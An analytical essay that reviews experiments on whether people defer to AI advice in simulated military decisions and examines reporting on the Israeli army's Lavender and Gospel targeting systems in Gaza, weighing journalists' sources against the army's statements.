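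In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two mistakes that experiments often treat as one. People can misjudge how often the AI is right, or they can know its accuracy and still choose badly in a particular case. Telling them the AI's accuracy may fix the first mistake, while the second may require an interface that makes them think harder.

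The participants misled by the robot mostly made the first mistake. Holbrook and colleagues propose remedies for the second, such as making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice. But their participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and thinking longer about a photograph without its symbol would have told them little.

The robot contradicted participants in half of the twelve rounds, which was only weak evidence that it was faulty. Holbrook and colleagues think one might have expected people to disregard such an adviser, but someone who believes he is guessing should expect even a perfect adviser to contradict him half the time. A person who is right 72% of the time would expect a 90% accurate adviser to disagree in about a third of rounds, and that adviser would have about a one-in-six chance of disagreeing in six or more of twelve.

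Feedback on whether the machine was right would have been much stronger evidence of its reliability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science and logic questions with a chatbot that always argued for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. After several conversations with feedback, the chatbot that was always right persuaded people 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without feedback, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 48%.

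So it was reasonable for Holbrook's participants to switch given what they believed, and they had little chance to correct the belief. But they formed it too readily. The robot told them it was fallible, and their only evidence of its skill was its description of itself and one practice round, in which it was programmed to agree with them. They may have assumed that researchers would not give them a useless partner. An analyst could assume the same of a system the army has issued, and would have better reason to than the participants did if the army has tested it, but no reason if it hasn't.

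### Would a human adviser have done the same?

Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so their experiments cannot separate trust in AI from deference to any second opinion. Jones and colleagues compared chatbots with human advisers and found that people trusted the chatbots 83% of the time and the humans 65%. Some of the deference may therefore be specific to AI, at least for questions about physics and probability.

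It is also unclear whether the thought of killing made anyone more careful. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* reports a general-knowledge test with nothing at stake, in which people reversed 58.3% of the answers that conflicted with advice presented as an AI's. This was the same rate as in Holbrook's first experiment. The exact match is a coincidence, and the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the rate in the drone simulation was hardly lower. Accuracy in the quiz stayed the same because the advice was about as accurate as the participants.

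As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the drone experiments. The same researchers ran the second experiment to replicate the first with a larger and more varied sample. Holbrook's laboratory has since moved on to simulated fires and shootings. In one study, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*, over half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

### Choosing a terrorist

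An earlier experiment, reported in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (Klichowski, 2020), used a human target and even less evidence. Klichowski told 1,500 people about an invented Facebook tool that scans a face and shows how many friends the person has and how often they post. Participants had to imagine a police officer in a room with six people, one of whom was a terrorist who would kill everyone within a minute. They then used only the two Facebook figures to choose whom the officer should "eliminate".

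Two of the six, C and F, were average on both figures. Almost nobody chose either of them without advice. When participants read that an AI had picked C, 35% picked C too, more than chose any other person. Asked why, they said they trusted AI, and one wrote, "Because that is what artificial intelligence suggested".

Klichowski treats C as a clearly wrong answer because nothing about C stood out, but a terrorist can have an average Facebook profile. The number of friends someone has is no evidence of terrorism either, so the people who chose the most frequent poster had no better grounds. With six suspects and no useful information, any adviser who is right more than one time in six is worth following. Although 65% of participants did not follow the AI's advice, the experiment shows that such advice can make people suspect someone they would otherwise have left alone. It can't show that the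 advice made their decisions less accurate.

Several participants explained their choices by saying that AI does not make mistakes. This reasoning is more worrying than the choices themselves, because someone who believes it has no reason to look for contrary evidence.

In a second experiment, 55 participants watched a humanoid robot with a police badge and a replica pistol choose C, and over 85% agreed with it. The experiment had no control group, 52 of the participants were women, and the participants had just seen a presentation about a famous humanoid robot. Klichowski also did not compare the AI's influence with a person's. He acknowledges the poor gender balance and the lack of replication. He nevertheless writes that the results confirm Harari's warning, in an earlier book, that developing AI without developing human awareness makes people more stupid, but two experiments with one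 made-up scenario cannot confirm such a broad claim.

### What a targeting analyst has that these people lacked

The main difference is that Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol to go on, while an analyst with a file can go back to the call records or ask for a translator. Holbrook and colleagues say themselves that the task does not resemble military target identification. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who judged for themselves before the AI contradicted them were more confident when they rightly rejected bad advice than when they wrongly followed it. Their own judgement may have held up better because they had faces to compare.

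Analysts can also wait, at least when the target isn't about to move. Participants in the simulation could only fire a missile or withdraw, and withdrawing was dangerous too. A different experiment would be needed to measure how many would have asked for another photograph.

The simulation may have been easier than the job in one respect, because participants formed their own view before they heard the robot's. Christo's analyst sees the seven first and may never form a separate judgement.

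Training, colleagues and legal duties could make military operators more or less likely than civilians to follow a machine's advice. An experienced analyst may know what a machine usually gets wrong, and the medical experiment *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* notes that experts tend to hesitate before using AI advice. A lawyer may ask for the evidence behind a score. But an analyst has superiors who want targets. None of the civilian participants risked being investigated for firing or losing a fellow soldier by not firing.

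The 58% and 67% don't predict how often military staff would accept a wrong nomination, because they come from people who had no training and no way to check the advice of a machine that had no information. Kahn and colleagues compared army cadets with civilians in an aircraft-identification task. An experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high; its abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

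## Do soldiers follow AI targeting advice?

The army cadets' aircraft-identification task was originally a test for civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave it to 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

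Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They could see enough to work out the answer in the first five rounds, but the last five were harder because one of the three features was completely hidden.

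After participants gave a first answer, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, usually offered an opinion, and participants could then change their answer. The instructions described the teammate as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected deference to AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it. Those who know a little may overestimate how well they understand it, a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, because they don't know how it fails. People with long experience in AI should have a better idea of when to check it.

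The results broadly fitted this curve. People with the least background were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference.

If the curve is right, an army that gives its analysts a half-day introduction to AI could make them more deferential than no training would. However, the survey compared people whose backgrounds already differed, and those who follow AI closely probably differ from other people in many ways that also affect how they treat advice.

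Most people at the upper end of the curve had probably heard a lot about AI and used it often, but perhaps few of them understood how it works. The index of background combined knowledge of AI with familiarity and everyday experience, and knowledge counted for only a fifth of it. Kahn and colleagues report that just 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Horowitz and Kahn thought civilians were reasonable stand-ins for military personnel, because fairly junior staff would do this sort of identification and there was no obvious reason they would do it differently from civilians. They could check this assumption with the cadets.

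### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues define algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice, and report it in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. They conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians but just as reluctant to accept good advice.

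Both pairs of percentages are easy to misread. The 9.0% and 3.9% are almost certainly shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The 702 civilians did five easier rounds each, or 3,510 in total, and about 45% of their rounds came with AI advice. That makes roughly 1,580, close to the 1,592 trials in the comparison. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 520, and the comparison has 516.

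If half of the advice was wrong, as expected from random assignment, civilians followed wrong advice in about 18% of the rounds where they received it, and cadets in about 8%. A regression in the same paper, limited to rounds with wrong advice, predicts 18.2% and 8.3%. The cadets still did much better than the civilians, but both rates are about twice the headline figures.

Even these rates include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, and so had no right answer to give up. We can estimate how common those rounds were from the practice rounds, where civilians' first answers were right 52% of the time and cadets' 77%. If that also held in the easier rounds, wrong advice made civilians abandon about 35% of their right answers, and cadets about 10%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit but people were still learning the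 task.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of the total (published) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice (estimate) | 18% | 8% |
| As a share of right answers the AI contradicted (rough estimate) | 35% | 10% |
| Did not switch to correct advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of the total (published) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
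| As a share of rounds with correct advice (estimate) | 90% | 89% |

The aversion figures are hard to believe because, as the last row shows, they would mean that both groups rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten. The figures are probably this high because Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only when a participant switches to it. A cadet who correctly answers "friendly" and keeps that answer after the AI agrees has not switched, and so appears to count as averse to the algorithm.

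Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's first answer. But if this reading is right, the measure has a bigger problem, because many of the people it counts as averse did not disagree with the AI. In that case, the similar percentages in the two groups are not evidence that military training leaves aversion unchanged.

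By the same counts, the advice turned 143 of the civilians' right answers into wrong ones and corrected about 80 wrong ones. For the cadets, it turned 20 right answers into wrong ones and corrected about 30. The figures for corrected answers are estimates that depend on half the advice being right, and they could easily be off by 20 for the civilians and ten for the cadets. Even so, the advice clearly made the civilians less accurate and probably did the cadets little harm.

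The advice was wrong half the time, so it should have contradicted about half of all first answers. On that assumption, civilians switched to the AI's answer in about 28% of disagreements and cadets in about 19%, compared with 58% in Holbrook's first drone experiment, where people had only a fading memory to rely on.

### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and the responsible use of AI, and the cadets scored almost twice as high as the civilians on knowledge of AI.

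The regression gives little support to the part about AI, since neither people's background in AI nor their trust in it had a significant effect on whether they followed wrong advice. It does not test for a curved relationship, so it could miss the pattern that Horowitz and Kahn found. But if knowledge of AI were the main reason for the gap, the regression would probably show some sign of it.

A simpler possibility is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. There were two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the average civilian was barely doing better than that by the end of practice. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer to the adviser's.

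Practice scores also had no significant effect in the regression. I don't think this rules out an effect of skill, because five practice rounds are a crude measure of it. Skilled participants are also less likely to abandon a right answer but have more right answers that wrong advice can contradict, and these two effects could cancel out in a regression that covers every round with wrong advice.

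The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, while the cadets were at an American academy and took it in 2025, when far more people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but people's willingness to change an answer on an AI's advice could have shifted in three years. Also, only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a little course credit, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

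The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians in some respects, and more likely to see beneficial uses for it. But slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the civilians tended to agree.

In the task itself, cadets hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. They switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% of rounds with human advice, a difference that could easily be chance. They did respond to the description of the adviser, switching in 8.5% of rounds when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The civilians showed no significant difference on either count. (A separate table in the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the levels.)

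Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' greater trust in the "well tested" adviser as a sign of good calibration. That response was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but chance decided the accuracy of both advisers, so the "well tested" one was right no more often than the other. Reliance calibrated to their actual accuracy would have meant ignoring both. Analysts who think like these cadets will trust a system more if their army tells them it has passed extensive tests, but whether they should depends on how good the tests were.

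### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Identifying an aircraft is a different task from approving a strike. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to testing the latter. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision support system used in military targeting and tested its effect on combat decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced on Schneier on Security, the results run contrary to "widespread fears of automation bias".

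*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research. Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, carried it out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

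Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical writers keep assuming people will rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations in war, although few have tested it. He points out that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as they are in a strike. His complaint is fair, because much of the evidence for deference comes from students, pilots and doctors. These experiments tested military personnel using something close to the relevant software.

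The University of Haifa project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a study in which participants would assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts, to see whether they would defer more to the AI. This is narrower than testing whether a human check works, because it doesn't by itself measure how often people notice that a target nomination is wrong.

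Suppose a DSS makes 100 nominations, of which ten are wrong. One group of officers approves 60 of them, but would have approved 80 if the same nominations had come from an intelligence officer. If these officers can't tell good nominations from bad, they will approve about six of the ten wrong ones and reject about 36 of the 90 correct ones. A second group approves 85 and rejects 15, including all ten wrong ones. The first group trusts the DSS less than the second does, but it approves more strikes on the wrong people.

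Preferring a human source does not rule out automation bias either. An officer can trust a DSS less than a colleague and still trust it more than its reliability warrants. Lower trust in the DSS counts as algorithm aversion only if the DSS is at least as reliable as the intelligence officer. If it is less reliable, some reluctance is appropriate. To distinguish these cases, researchers need nominations that they know to be right or wrong, as in the aircraft task.

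The finding about collateral damage could have several explanations. Participants may have doubted that software could judge who else was in a building, in which case proof that the system counts civilians accurately might reassure them. Or they may have wanted a person to share the responsibility for dead civilians, since a commander can question an intelligence officer and an investigation can hold that officer to account. Better accuracy might then make little difference.

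Either way, the result fits poorly with the idea that soldiers use machines to avoid guilt. In this view, sometimes called moral buffering, people find a terrible decision easier if they can attribute part of it to a computer. If that were the main influence, one would expect the DSS to be most attractive when many civilians might die, but participants were especially reluctant to follow its advice in those cases. However, nobody in an experiment has killed anyone, so participants have less guilt to avoid.

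The result is also hard to apply in practice because human and machine sources are often not separate in a real kill chain. In Christo's case, software produced the score, an analyst confirmed it and a report went up to the commanders. If the report had presented the identification as the analyst's own, the commanders might have treated it as a human officer's judgment. People who distrust a DSS may therefore readily approve its nominations once a colleague has passed them on, even if the colleague spent three minutes on the file.

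It is also unclear why the gap disappeared. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show some of the basis for a recommendation, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. The added detail might have helped participants distinguish strong cases from weak ones, or it might have made every case look stronger. Approval rates for the two sources can't show which happened.

### What American officers say they trust

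Researchers have also asked military personnel which systems they would trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 conjoint experiment by Paul Lushenko in the US military. In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe hypothetical cases to participants and randomly vary several features, such as what a system does and how closely humans oversee it. They then compare the answers to estimate how much each feature matters, even if participants could not have explained their own preferences.

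According to Kahn and colleagues, this experiment and an earlier survey of American cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that some military samples trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how armed forces should use and oversee it. This fits the attitudes of the West Point cadets, who were keen on AI but wary of its limits.

It makes blind faith in machines less likely among American officers generally. But an officer can sincerely favour close human oversight and then provide very little of it on a busy night. Stated trust is closer to an opinion about policy than to a measure of how someone handles a particular file. People can even underestimate a machine's accuracy and still follow most of its mistakes because they don't look at the gauges, as Skitka's students did.

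Brookings' *Trust but verify* notes that military technology can underperform if its users don't trust it, for example when they are slow to approve targets. Such a delay matters when an enemy rocket launcher is about to move, but it could save a targeted man who may only be delivering bread.

### Australian cadets with a gun camera

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken et al. had 81 trainee officers in Australia play the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon that protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The participants watched twelve video clips of about 20 seconds each and decided whether to shoot, steering a crosshair with a mouse and clicking to fire.

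The researchers had filmed volunteers acting out two situations. In one, a stranger in civilian or military clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera and approached a member of the friendly force. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The instructions warned that civilians in the area also carried weapons, so a weapon alone didn't make someone a legitimate target. Participants could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, for example when the stranger aimed a rifle at their colleagues.

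Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and captions like those that object-recognition software draws around people and things. The captions could be correct or incorrect. The labels made no detectable difference to the participants' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the participants trusted their own eyes enough to give the labels no significant weight, whereas optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that operators will pay attention to such software.

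The study could have missed a small effect. Its 81 participants each judged twelve clips, for a total of 972 decisions. If a third of these came from each type of clip, and participants were wrong about a fifth of the time, then the error rates with correct and incorrect labels could differ by up to about six percentage points through chance alone. The exact margin depends on how consistent each person was, but an effect of two or three points would probably not show up. In an army that reviews thousands of nominations, an effect of that size would mean wrong decisions about many people.

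The labels were also a modest form of advice, since they named objects on the screen and did not recommend shooting anyone. Someone who can see a phone in a woman's hand has good reason to ignore a caption that calls it a gun. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see.

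This limit may help explain why the Australian result differs from the others. Holbrook's civilians could no longer see the symbol they had to remember, and they deferred to the AI most of the time. The West Point cadets could check the wings and tail, though only for a few seconds, and they usually kept their answers. The Australians watched the stranger throughout the clip and apparently paid little attention to the software. The tasks and participants differed in many other ways, so this pattern is plausible but not established.

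If it holds, an army should expect more deference from an analyst than from a gunner. A gunner can see whether someone is aiming a rifle, but an analyst who receives a score based on two weeks of phone calls has to reconstruct part of the case to check it. The Israeli experiments suggest that people may instead respond to the same problem by refusing a strike when a machine is the only authority for it. How easy it is to refuse probably matters. Holbrook told his participants that withdrawing could also get civilians killed, whereas an officer who declines a strike in a survey doesn't have to explain the decision to anyone.

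### From a survey to a targeting cell

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. At one nomination every two minutes, an analyst would review 240 in an eight-hour shift, and do the same the next day. Fatigue is likely to make those checks less thorough, and the survey was too short to measure that effect.

Short experiments also have trouble imitating an accurate system. If a system is right 95% of the time, someone who sees ten recommendations has a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes, so researchers studying responses to mistakes have to include many more of them. In the aircraft task, half of the advice was wrong, which no army would knowingly accept. Earlier research found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines, so these experiments may underestimate the bias that develops after six months with a system that is usually right. However, participants received no feedback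 in the main rounds, so we can't be sure how many noticed that the advice was poor.

After months of use, analysts may instead learn that a system regularly mistakes delivery drivers for couriers, and check those cases more carefully. But they can only learn this if someone tells them who the people they approved as targets turned out to be.

The participants also had no commander who expected a certain number of targets by morning, and no colleagues under fire who needed a quick decision. War on the Rocks describes how operational pressure tends to turn human judgement into a bottleneck to remove. In a unit that measures its output, an analyst who sends back every fourth nomination for more evidence will look slow, even though her work may be excellent.

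Kahn and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that if an army's procedures call for personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, senior decision-makers are at fault rather than the individual operator. They propose experiments on teams, and further work with non-commissioned officers and more experienced officers. These participants might defer more than individual cadets did, or less, if sergeants with long experience are readier to challenge a recommendation.

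Real stakes could also make people more careful than they are in a simulation. Soldiers who know that a strike will kill a family may read the file again, and the Israeli participants were especially hesitant about a DSS when expected civilian harm was high. But these participants knew that researchers would examine their answers, and someone who wants to appear responsible can easily reject a doubtful strike on a questionnaire.

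Hesitation about each nomination doesn't necessarily mean fewer strikes. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Even if officers rejected nine of every ten of the system's nominations, they would still approve about 1,800 a year.

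## Who chose the targets in Gaza?

The Israeli army had sped up its search for targets before the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find about 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that a machine the army switched on for an 11-day war in May 2021 produced 100 a day. His remarks appear in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call.

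On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that then ruled Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. By its own count, the Israeli army attacked 15,000 targets in the next 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. Officers who had served in earlier wars told +972 that 100 to 200 attacks a day had used up every target of military value within weeks. This time the army could generate new targets with the Gospel, a system that marks buildings and other sites, and Lavender, which marks people.

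### Buildings and people

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with these systems for an investigation published in December 2024 and reprinted in the NZ Herald. They said the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) combines the estimates of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a list called the target bank.

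The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) similarly say that the Gospel points an analyst to objects that are more likely to have a military connection, and that the analyst then examines the basis for the suggestion. The two accounts differ on how thorough that examination was. A former intelligence officer told +972 that a person goes over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Another source said that his unit worked from a checklist and that its superiors judged it by the number of targets it produced.

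Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The army trained it on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, to find people who resemble them. The Post's sources said a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, if their name appeared in Hamas files, or if they often changed their address and phone number.

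The last of these signs probably became less informative once the war started. By late November 2023 the fighting had displaced 1.7 million people, most of Gaza's population, and one of +972's sources said that people in a war change phones all the time. The army may have adjusted for this, but RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

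A score becomes a nomination only when someone sets a cut-off, as with Christo's seven. In a 2023 lecture that +972 obtained, an officer introduced as Colonel Yoav said that his people rank the results and set the threshold. He ran the data science centre of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence corps.

### Twenty seconds for each name

Six intelligence officers who served in the war described to +972 how the army used Lavender. In earlier wars, the army had attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after officers had checked the evidence on each one, found his address and established when he was there. After 7 October, it decided to make every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such attacks, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it did not know who they were.

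About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified a connection to Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then approved it for general use. From then on, the sources said, the army essentially asked officers to treat Lavender's selections as orders. Officers did not have to find out why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence.

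Officers still had to check that the target was a man, because the military wings have no women and a woman's name suggested a mistake. An officer whom +972 calls B. said this took him about 20 seconds, and that it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. He seems to have had little more to work from than a name and a recording. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

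This check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said that phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes. The system also confused militants with police officers, civil defence workers, relatives, and people with the same name and nickname.

Other software then tracked the men who had passed the check. One program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted a targeting officer when a man entered his family's home, and the officer marked the house for bombing, often at night. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save the more expensive ones. It also set in advance how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. Some of the best-known claims have less support than others, because they come from only one or two of the officers who gave accounts.

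| Claim in +972's report | Who makes it | The army's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | No such kill list exists |
| It was right in 90% of a sample | "The sources", without a number | Gives no figure |
| A reviewer spent about 20 seconds on a name | One officer, B. | An analyst examines every target independently |
| The only check was that the target was male | "Sources", without a number | The same |
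| The army tracked men to their homes and bombed them there | "The sources", without a number | Rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |
| A strike on a junior militant could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians | Two officers, one for each figure | Commanders assess each strike individually |

+972 Magazine later wrote that "intelligence officers" had admitted to spending 20 seconds on a strike, but the original investigation attributes the figure to one person describing his own work. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's reporting on them is not independent confirmation.

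B. said that the number of people the system marked peaked at 37,000 and changed all the time, depending on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. +972 doesn't say how many of those people the army attacked.

The 90% figure came from a sample of 300, so chance would probably move it by no more than three or four percentage points, but it also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They tested for a connection to Hamas, which employed police officers and civil servants as well as fighters. A source who worked with the data science team said that the training data for "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

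B. also said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets. A lower threshold adds people whom the system scored as less likely to be militants, so a sample drawn at the higher threshold would overstate the accuracy of the longer list.

The officers also disagree about the timing. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and that the army stopped it to save bombs. But the army approved the automatic use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, and another source said it was a few weeks before everyone the system had marked was entered into the tracking software. If E. is right, the automatic procedure had barely started when these attacks ended. The others describe a longer campaign. They may have served in different units or at different times, but their accounts don't establish how many strikes were based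 on Lavender and a 20-second check.

### The army's answer

In a statement The Guardian published in April as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and commanders assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike. A spokesman also said every target needs approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander (UPI, 2024).

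It is hard to believe the April statement's claim that the army does not use AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. In his lecture, Colonel Yoav described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. Three people also described Lavender's scores to the Post.

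In its longer statement, published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF does not repeat that sentence. It denies that the Gospel and Lavender select targets autonomously, and says that neither can be the sole basis for identifying one. +972 agrees that Israel was not using fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. B. was an intelligence officer who approved targets, so the rule that an officer must approve each one doesn't contradict his story. The dispute is about what he had to do before approving a target.

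On this point the army mostly cites its rules, while +972's sources describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if the army relaxed the rules for a few weeks or units ignored them. In its June statement, the army refers to the regulations "in force" and says it updates its procedures as needed. The statement therefore doesn't establish which instructions an officer had in October 2023, though the army presents its description as an answer to the reports about that period.

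It is also unclear how independent an analyst's examination can be. The IDF says its tools organise intelligence that analysts have already gathered and assessed, and produce nothing an analyst couldn't otherwise obtain. An analyst can reassess that intelligence, but if it attributes a phone to the wrong brother, rereading the calls may not reveal the mistake. The analyst would then need evidence from elsewhere, such as from an informant who knows the family. The IDF requires analysts to consider additional information only to the extent that it is relevant.

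### Disputes inside the army

The Post's sources described a rule that would have supplied such evidence. Before the war, the army required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a prediction from Lavender. Two people told the Post that the army cut this to one when the war began. Vetting took from three minutes to five hours, which suggests that some analysts did much more than B. But one soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction, and another person confirmed that at times the target only had to be male. This person thought it acceptable to halve the work in a war, but added, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

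Officers in Unit 8200 had been arguing for years about the quality of machine-assisted intelligence. An internal audit found that some Arabic-language software failed to understand important slang. For example, Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell which one a caller meant. Another audit found one program less accurate than a human officer. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, was expanding its engineering side and cutting its Arabic specialists, according to three of the Post's sources. In a book he published under a pen name, Sariel had called people a "human bottleneck" in the production of targets. Former commanders worried about what two sources called a "religious attitude" to AI.

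Commanders learned of only part of these disputes because the reports they received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but a former senior official doubted that even the person writing the report always knew which kind of source a finding had. The Israeli personnel who hesitated over machine recommendations in experiments knew where the information came from, whereas a commander reading such a report could not trust a finding more or less because a machine had produced it.

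The Post's soldier also objected to how his unit estimated civilian harm. For a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, the unit counted the phones connected to a nearby mast and divided by the number of people who normally lived in the district. A building got a green light if the result was 25% or less, and a commander then decided whether to bomb it. If each phone counted as one person, a district of 10,000 people with 2,500 connected phones would meet that threshold. But 5,000 people would still be there if the average phone owner had stayed with one child who had no phone. The district-wide figure is also a poor guide to how many people are in a particular house, which could be full of relatives even if most people had left the district.

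Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four of the IDF's digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate, but it has not given outsiders the access they would need to test this.

The limits on civilian deaths have more support than the 20-second figure. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies, put the limit at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member, and the New York Times reported 20 in December 2024, according to the Post. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, said the limit in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level target. Some soldiers may have spoken to more than one of these organisations, so the reports may not be independent.

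The Associated Press (carried by Fortune, 2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the October attack. This shows how fast the army adopted commercial AI, but not how much of that use was related to targeting. +972's sources said the mass listing of junior militants had already stopped by March.

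+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported in 2025 that a classified database listed about 8,900 militants killed by that May. If the 83% figure is right, the army killed about five civilians for every militant. It could have done this without misidentifying any targets, because the reported limits allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior fighter. We therefore can't infer from the death toll how often Lavender was wrong or whether its reviewers trusted it too much.

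### Deference or orders?

Harari describes two camps, and +972's sources clearly support the one that says the Israelis bomb the targets the AI selects. But an officer might approve a target in 20 seconds either because he trusts the machine or because his superiors have told him to approve its choices.

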